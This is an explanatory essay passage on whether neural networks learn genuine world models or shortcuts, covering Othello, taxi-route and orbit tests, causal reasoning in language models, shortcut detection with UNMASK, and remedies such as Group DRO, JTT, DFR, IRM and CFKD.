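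The result depends on the games the network was trained on. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested two of the Othello networks, one trained on artificially generated games and the other on championship games. They replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves and let it continue. The network trained on artificial games still made almost no illegal moves, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

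Champions avoid most legal moves, so their games cover a narrow range of positions. A network can predict these games well by learning what good players usually do, much as the networks with biased words learned each word's usual role. One Othello network therefore has a world model, but it is doubtful that another with the same design does.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa and colleagues used a similar test on networks trained to give directions for taxi journeys in New York. Given a starting point and a destination, a network produced a list of turns. It could give valid routes between places it hadn't seen paired in training, which might suggest that it had learned the street map.

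To check, the researchers compared different routes that end at the same intersection. The turns possible from there do not depend on the route taken to reach it. If "left, then straight on, then right" is possible after arriving from the north, it should also be possible after a longer route to the same point. A network that permits a continuation after one route but rules it out after the other does not have a consistent map.

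One of the networks, trained on random journeys, scored 100% on this comparison when it covered only the next turn, but 50% on the full test, which covered longer continuations. The one-turn test is easy because many intersections allow the same few turns, so a network could pass it without distinguishing one intersection from another.

The map reconstructed from a network's directions contained streets that couldn't exist. The network's routes also became less reliable when it had to take detours. A network that has learned common sequences of turns may lack the accurate map it would need to find a way around a closed road.

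Long tests give a network more chances to make a mistake, so the 50% score doesn't mean that half the map was wrong. A network that got each turn right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get through 69 turns without an error only half the time. Such a network might have a good map but sometimes make mistakes when using it. The detours and the impossible streets are better evidence that this network's map was faulty.

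### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can make accurate predictions about a physical system without learning the law behind it. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets for centuries before Newton explained their orbits. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on orbits had learned the law behind them.

Researchers trained a neural network on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict each planet's next position. They then trained it briefly on a few examples to report the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need few examples to learn the new task.

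The forces the network predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity. Formulas fitted to these forces were meaningless and differed between sets of solar systems. The network seems to have learned separate rules of thumb that worked for the orbits it was trained on.

This test measures what a network can easily learn next, so it could miss a law that the network encodes in a form that is hard to convert into a force. Positions also follow regular curves, so training a network to predict only the next position may do little to make it represent force. The result shows that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law, but it doesn't show that no network trained on orbits could learn the law, especially if the training includes situations in which the curves alone give wrong answers.

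### Learning to experiment by watching

All these networks learned by predicting data they had no control over. It is often argued that such passive learners can't acquire causal knowledge because they never intervene. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested this in 2023 using records of an expert's interventions.

In each record, the expert changed several variables one at a time to find out which ones affected a goal, then used what it had found to achieve that goal. The network learned to imitate these records without trying anything itself. When the researchers then let it act in new cases, whose causal links had never appeared in training, it carried out its own experiments and used the results.

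The network had learned a method for finding causes. It could not have succeeded by memorising which variable causes what, because the answers were new. This result is consistent with the theorems about observation and intervention, because the records contained the expert's interventions.

### Causal parrots and questions that memory can't answer

Zečević and colleagues suspect that language models learn causal facts from text but cannot infer them on their own, and call such models "causal parrots".

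If a model only recites text, it should fail when no text contains the answer. A tester can check this by asking about invented variables. Suppose that more zorb always produces more flim, that more flim always produces more plonk, and that zorb affects plonk in no other way. The tester asks what happens to plonk if someone fixes the level of flim and then doubles the zorb. The correct answer is that plonk does not change.

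Plonk does not change, because flim can no longer respond. A model that had learned only that zorb and plonk rise together would predict that plonk rises. The invented words prevent a model from recalling a memorized answer, but its training may have included many questions with the same structure under other names. A good test therefore has to vary the structure as well, for example by adding a second route from zorb to plonk or reversing one of the arrows.

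In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested language models on similar questions. They listed which lettered variables were correlated and asked whether a causal conclusion followed. Most models did little better than guessing. Extra training on such questions raised the models' scores, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. These results support the parrot explanation for models of that time, but they are poor evidence about current models, many of which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

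Llama3-70B's success with random words is evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat associations from their training text, because the model applied a pattern it had just been shown. But completing an ABA pattern involves no intervention, so a model could do it perfectly and still get the zorb question wrong.

### Which shortcuts a text classifier really uses

Text classifiers can also take shortcuts. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs that share many words often have the label "follows". A model that relies on this overlap will wrongly decide that "the lawyer thanked the doctor" follows from "the doctor thanked the lawyer".

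Finding such a pattern in the data doesn't show that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested separately whether a pattern was in the data and whether a model used it. A language model generated 625 candidate patterns, each written as a short piece of code that could check for the pattern in any pair of sentences. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the researchers kept ten patterns that were linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.

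They then tested BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models from 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o rewrote sentence pairs to remove each pattern without changing the relationship between the sentences, and another model checked the result. If the classifier relied on the pattern, its confidence in the associated label should have dropped. The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa. The table shows five of these patterns.

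| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average drop in the label's probability | Confirmed in BERT | Confirmed in RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
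| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | No | No |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is linked to a label, with 1 meaning no link. The last pattern in the table has by far the strongest link, but the edits didn't confirm that either model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model won't necessarily exploit a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is a weak example. Its average drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drop for one or two patterns that the test did confirm. Only 1% of the contradictory pairs contain the pattern, so there may have been too few to be sure.

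The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is more convincing. Both models were fine-tuned on the same MNLI sentence pairs, but removing three of the patterns that BERT relied on changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than three points. RoBERTa had been pretrained on much more text, which may have given it better cues for recognising a contradiction. Listing the correlations in the MNLI pairs would not have revealed this difference.

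Ravuru and Srivastava point out that rewriting a sentence can change more than the targeted pattern, and that they often removed several patterns at once, so the drops may overstate the effect of each one. When they checked 100 edited pairs by hand, 94 still had the right label.

The same test found no shortcuts on film reviews. Words such as "awful" and "superb" strongly predicted the label, but removing particular groups of them hardly changed BERT's predictions. BERT may still have used such words, because the edits had to preserve each review's opinion, which other words could still express.

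Deciding what counts as a shortcut still takes human judgement. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 52 points in one training run. That is a harmful shortcut, because naming a group isn't an insult. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 67 points. UNMASK lists those words as a spurious cue too, but many people would say that insults are what makes a comment toxic.

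## What attempted remedies show about the cause

A test like UNMASK can show that a model relies on a cue, but not why it learned to. Attempted remedies can help explain why, because each one changes some parts of training and leaves others alone. If a network stops relying on snow after engineers change only how much each picture counts in training, the pictures and the network's design must have been good enough, and the weighting was at least part of the cause. But a remedy can also work by adding something new, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

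### Making the exceptions count for more

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, and a small group of pictures contributes little to an average. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) lowers the loss of the worst group instead. Engineers first divide the training pictures into groups, such as plows in snow, plows on bare road, buses in snow and buses on bare road. If L(g, θ) is the average loss in group g for a network with weights θ, training looks for

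min over θ of [ max over g of L(g, θ) ].

Suppose one network has a loss of 0.05 on typical pictures and 3 on the exceptions, which are one picture in twenty. Another has a loss of 0.3 on both groups. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, and by that measure the first network is better, with an average of about 0.2. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, and by that measure the second is better, with 0.3 compared to 3. In practice, the program multiplies each group's loss by a weight and raises that weight while the group's loss stays high.

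*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the study that introduced *Waterbirds*, explains that plain group DRO fails on large networks because they can fit every training picture. Once the average loss is close to zero, the worst group's loss is too, so a network that has merely memorised the exceptions satisfies the objective. Changing the weighting with group DRO helped only when Sagawa and colleagues also made memorising harder, through early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. This fits the account by Puli and colleagues, in which a network uses the shortcut for typical examples and memorises the rest.

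Group DRO requires someone to record the spurious cue in every training picture. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a network's own mistakes to find the exceptions:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a short time, and list the training pictures it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network from the start on all the pictures, counting each listed picture several times.

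In the collection of 500 plows and 500 buses, a first network that classifies by the snow gets 25 plows on bare road and 25 buses in snow wrong. If each of these 50 examples is counted 19 times, the 25 plows on bare road count as much as the 475 in snow, and the same holds for the buses. Snow is then uncorrelated with the label. In the two-weight model from earlier, the first step of training would leave the snow's weight at zero.

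The first network has to stop training at the right moment. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that it must train long enough to acquire the shortcut, since otherwise its mistakes won't correspond to the exceptions. If it trains for too long, it may memorise the exceptions, leaving no mistakes to list. Choosing when to stop usually requires the group labels that JTT was meant to avoid. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, note that JTT uses these labels to choose its settings as well as its stopping point. When they withheld the labels, JTT did substantially worse than ordinary training on GRACE, an international registry of heart patients.

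Labelling some groups doesn't protect the others. If engineers record whether each picture shows snow but not whether the vehicle is upright, Group DRO has no direct control over the loss on overturned buses. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any population divided into groups has at least one group whose omission means that either ordinary training solves the incomplete problem as well as Group DRO does, or some Group DRO solution is worse than ordinary training for the omitted group. The proof doesn't imply that every omission does harm, but it gives reason to doubt that Group DRO protects against errors on poses that nobody thought to list.

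### Retraining only the last layer

The most informative remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains only a network's last layer, which multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed data. They then freeze every other layer and fit a new last layer on a much smaller set of pictures in which all the groups are the same size.

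Freezing the earlier layers lets the experiment test whether they represent the blade. If they had discarded information about the blade, no choice of weights in the last layer could recover it, and the new layer would do no better than the old one at telling a plow from a bus when both are on bare road. A large improvement therefore means that the frozen layers already represented the blade and the old last layer gave it too little weight.

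The table gives published results on *Waterbirds* and on the celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues and the last from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | *Waterbirds*, average | *Waterbirds*, worst group | Hair colour, average | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
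| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

Ordinary training scores higher here than the roughly 60% on *Waterbirds* mentioned earlier because Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy. All three remedies lower average accuracy, as expected when a network stops using a cue that helps on data like the training data.

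DFR did about as well as Group DRO, which retrains every layer, so on these two tasks most of the problem was in how the network used its features. It is less clear where the features came from. Studies of these methods, including the one by Gourabathina and colleagues, usually start from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of categories of bird. Such a network could recognise a good deal about birds before training on *Waterbirds*. DFR's success shows that training on skewed pictures didn't erase that knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that a new network would have acquired it from those pictures alone.

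The theory of the XOR problem allows both outcomes. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest DFR works by finding the units that learned the true rule and giving them more weight. When exceptions are extremely rare, the network hardly learns the true rule, which would leave DFR with almost nothing to reweight.

DFR also depends on how the features are arranged. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes DFR as assuming that ordinary training acquires features "well and independently". If a single unit responded only to a blade surrounded by snow, the last layer could change that unit's weight but couldn't separate the blade from the snow.

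A network may also learn the core feature in its early layers and lose part of it before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

### Searching for links that hold everywhere

Reweighting needs a list of groups. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only to know which environment each picture came from. It divides the network into a part Φ that turns a picture into features and a classifier w that turns the features into a label. If R(e) is the average loss in environment e, IRM looks for

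min over Φ and w of Σ R(e)(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment e taken separately.

The condition is meant to rule out cues like snow. Suppose snow matches the label in 95% of one city's pictures and 80% of another's. For a classifier that uses only snow, coded as +1 or −1, the weight with the lowest logistic loss is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in the first city and ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4, in the second. No single weight is best in both, so snow fails the condition. If a visible blade predicts the label equally well in both cities, one classifier can be best in both, so the blade meets the condition.

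Checking this condition exactly would require solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. They fix the classifier at w = 1 and minimise

Σ [ R(e)(Φ) + λ × (slope of R(e)(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero when no small change to w would lower the loss in that environment, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On coloured digits like those Pezeshki and colleagues used, IRM reached about 67% accuracy when the colours were mostly reversed, compared with 17% for ordinary training. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75%.

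That is strong evidence for the idea in a small case, with one spurious cue whose reliability differed between two known environments. Larger problems don't meet several of these conditions. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) proved that even for linear models, IRM can rely on a spurious cue unless there are more environments than dimensions of spurious variation. For example, ten cities aren't enough if the misleading scenery can vary in ten independent ways. For nonlinear models, they constructed a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's condition but still behaves like one from ordinary training when the environment changes enough.

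Memorisation can also make the penalty ineffective. When a large network fits every training picture with high confidence, the loss in each environment and its slope are both close to zero. The penalty then vanishes, whether the network relies on blades or on snow combined with memorised exceptions.

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their software, DomainBed, to compare such methods with ordinary training. Earlier papers had each used their own networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. DomainBed runs every method under the same conditions, with equal tuning effort, on seven image collections, including the camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. No method beat the average accuracy of carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without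 looking at the new environment. IRM depends heavily on λ, and a value that works can be hard to find from training environments alone.

Later comparisons haven't reversed this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that independent benchmarks often give mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matches or beats the specialised methods. On the heart registry, Gourabathina and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% for IRM and 93.3% for ordinary training. The registry result is weak evidence about IRM's central idea, though, because the comparison withheld all group labels and the groups were rare combinations of age and sex with no known link to a shortcut.

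DomainBed may also be a poor test of whether removing spurious cues helps. A method that removes them can gain accuracy only if the cues reverse, or at least weaken a lot, between training and testing. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks contain no such change. For example, if pictures from a new camera trap differ mainly in being darker, a network that is better at recognising animals in general will also do better on them, and ignoring the scenery will help little. I conclude that IRM has an appealing theory and one good small demonstration, but nobody has shown that its objective makes large image networks reliably better.

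### Changing the pictures

The most direct way to test whether the data caused a shortcut is to train twice on data that differ only in the suspected correlation. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, using classifiers that chose between five sounds, including applause, a car and liquid. One training set used liquid clips in which a woman was also speaking, and the other used liquid clips without her speech. The clips for the other four sounds were the same in both sets.

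Each classifier's score was the average of its accuracy on clips of the target sound, liquid, and its accuracy on clips of other sounds, so a classifier that never answered "liquid" would score 0.5. On clips without speech, the classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 and the one trained with speech scored 0.579. If the second classifier made no mistakes on the other sounds, it recognised only about 16% of the liquid clips. On clips with speech, the second classifier scored 0.847, so an ordinary test would not have revealed this weakness.

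Both classifiers took their features from the same frozen, pretrained network, so both had the features needed to recognise liquid, and the training clips determined whether each classifier used them. This supports the interpretation that DFR addresses underused features. However, speech may partly drown out the water, in which case the second classifier also had poorer examples to learn from.

In the same experiment, classifiers learned shortcuts when applause was paired with laughter, birds with wind, and cars with male speech, but not when dogs were paired with ticking clocks. The classifier trained on dogs with clocks scored 0.791 when the clock was present and 0.797 when it was absent. A correlation in the data was evidently not enough to produce a shortcut. Simplicity bias might explain this if a bark is easier to detect than a clock, but Bolaños and colleagues didn't measure that.

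Nobody can curate hundreds of millions of pictures this carefully, so researchers have asked whether variety alone has the same effect. The main example is CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. It learned by matching 400 million images to their captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a school bus". When tested on sketches or unusual views instead of ordinary photographs, CLIP lost much less accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet.

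Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, its variety, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original text for more than 400,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style model on those pairs. This model was hardly more robust than a network trained on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Changing where the pictures came from made a large difference, so they concluded that variety was the main cause. Language matters indirectly, because captions allow training on web pictures that nobody has labelled.

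More varied training data can help in two ways. It may weaken the link between snow and plows, so that a network has to learn what a plow looks like, or it may include pictures like the ones in the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated these two effects in 2025 by removing drawings, paintings and other stylised images from a large web collection before training CLIP. They found that much of CLIP's usual success on such images depended on having trained on similar ones. Similarly, a model may recognise an overturned bus because it has seen many vehicles on their sides.

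Web data also contains spurious correlations. The CounterAnimal test, by Wang and colleagues (2024), sorts photographs of each animal by background. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but only about 71% on grass. Training on several times as much web data did little to narrow such gaps, while larger models and better-filtered data helped more. Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on the same photographs, but Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds based on where a CLIP model failed, so the test was bound to be harder for CLIP.

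Newer models still show the weakness. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, for example, Qwen3.5 recognised snowplows less often when there was no snowdrift. More varied data reduces reliance on any one cue, but apparently doesn't remove cues that accompany an object almost everywhere people photograph it.

### Building in structure

Marcus's preferred remedy is a hybrid, in which a neural network handles perception and a symbolic program applies rules. Hybrids have had successes where the input is already symbolic. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a language model, which suggests extra points and lines, with a program that derives consequences by strict rules. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

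Images are harder, because a neural network still has to turn them into symbols. Yi and colleagues (2018) built a hybrid system that lists the objects in a simple rendered scene, then runs a small program to answer questions about them. When they tested it on scenes that swapped the colours cubes and cylinders had in training, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 64%. The reasoning program had not changed, but the network that recognised shapes had learned to rely on colour. The researchers fixed this using their own knowledge that colour doesn't determine shape. They gave the network grey pictures to identify shapes, and accuracy returned to about 98%. The result is old and the scenes were very simple, but it shows that a symbolic program can reason correctly from a false description.

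Building structure into the network has helped when engineers knew what structure to add. The component for undoing rotations solved Dinh and Deny's digit problem, and shared weights solved the copying problem, both without new data. Neither solution shows how to build in knowledge of how the parts of a bus are arranged.

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover the separate factors behind a picture, such as the vehicle, the weather and the camera angle, along with the causal links between them. A model that recovered them could change the weather in its description of a scene without changing the vehicle. The theory gives conditions under which the factors can be recovered, but most measured successes are on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues (2025) built a simple optical device whose true factors they controlled, and chose it because the methods should work there. All the methods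 they tried failed to recover the factors, and most also failed on a simplified simulation of the device.

Models trained on video do better, and they test LeCun's expectation that prediction would supply the missing knowledge. V-JEPA, from his group at Meta, predicts its own internal features for the hidden parts of a video instead of the pixels. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues showed it pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, such as a video in which an object vanishes behind a screen. In one test, V-JEPA's predictions were worse for the impossible video in 98% of the pairs. Models that predict pixels did little better than chance, so what a model predicts seems to matter as well as the data.

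Most models fell back to around chance on IntPhys 2, a harder test that Meta released the same year, while people were nearly always right. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects, and it succeeded 65% to 80% of the time. These are measured gains in predicting and acting, but none of the tests sets an object against a misleading background, so we can't tell from them whether such a model would recognise a bus by its parts on a road where plows are more common.

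### Five remedies under equal conditions

Delzer and Bender compared five remedies on the same biased networks, with very little data. They used nine classification tasks, including hair colour, breast cancer in tissue samples, and the brightness of a small square. In eight of them, each rare group made up 1% of 1,000 pictures, or ten pictures, with eight used for training and two for choosing the settings. Every network was a ResNet-18 that started from random weights.

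Two of the remedies were Group DRO and DFR. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both start by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the spurious cue. P-ClArC then removes differences along that direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. The fifth remedy, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. For example, if adding snow to a picture of a bus changes the prediction to "plow", the teacher still labels it a bus, and the altered picture is added to the training set with that label.

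The table averages the published results over the nine tasks. In the third column, every group counts equally, however few pictures it has.

| Method | Needs labels for the spurious cue | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | No | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Yes, for a balanced set and for choosing settings | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes, for all pictures | 71.3% | 48.4% |
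| P-ClArC | Yes, for a representative sample | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Yes, for a representative sample | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | No, but needs a teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% |

DFR's low score seems to be weak evidence against the idea that networks learn core features but underuse them. In most tasks, DFR had only 32 pictures for retraining, all from the original training set, and the network usually classified them perfectly already. The loss was then close to zero, so retraining changed almost nothing. The exception was a task with microscope images of ovarian follicles, where DFR had 93 pictures per group and the network had not memorised them. In that task, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, more than any other method.

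The small-square task is harder to explain this way. When background brightness almost always matched the label, DFR raised worst-group accuracy only from 1.8% to 4.8%, while Group DRO reached 50.3% with the same number of exceptions. Group DRO can change every layer, so the last layer probably wasn't the only source of the problem. Delzer and Bender suggest that the network separates such simple features better in its earlier layers. But Group DRO trained on far more pictures in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing every layer.

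Delzer and Bender also tried to replace the labels for the spurious cue with automatic ones. They used SpRAy, which maps the parts of each picture that influenced the network and groups pictures with similar maps. It failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine tasks. Sometimes it grouped pictures by another feature, such as a black bar that appeared across some tissue samples, all in one class. The bar may have been a second, unplanned shortcut.

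With only two pictures from a rare group, choosing the best settings is largely a matter of luck. A network that guesses on that group gets both right a quarter of the time. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%. A long search for good settings is therefore likely to turn up a network that looks repaired but isn't. This hurt RR-ClArC most, because it has many settings to choose.

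CFKD's lead also needs some caution, partly because Bender helped to develop it. The teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation, so it supplied exactly the information that the biased pictures lacked. Even with this teacher, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% on one version of the tissue task, and the researchers couldn't find out why. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert. With four altered versions of each picture, a pathologist would have to judge about 4,000 images to repair a network trained on 1,000.
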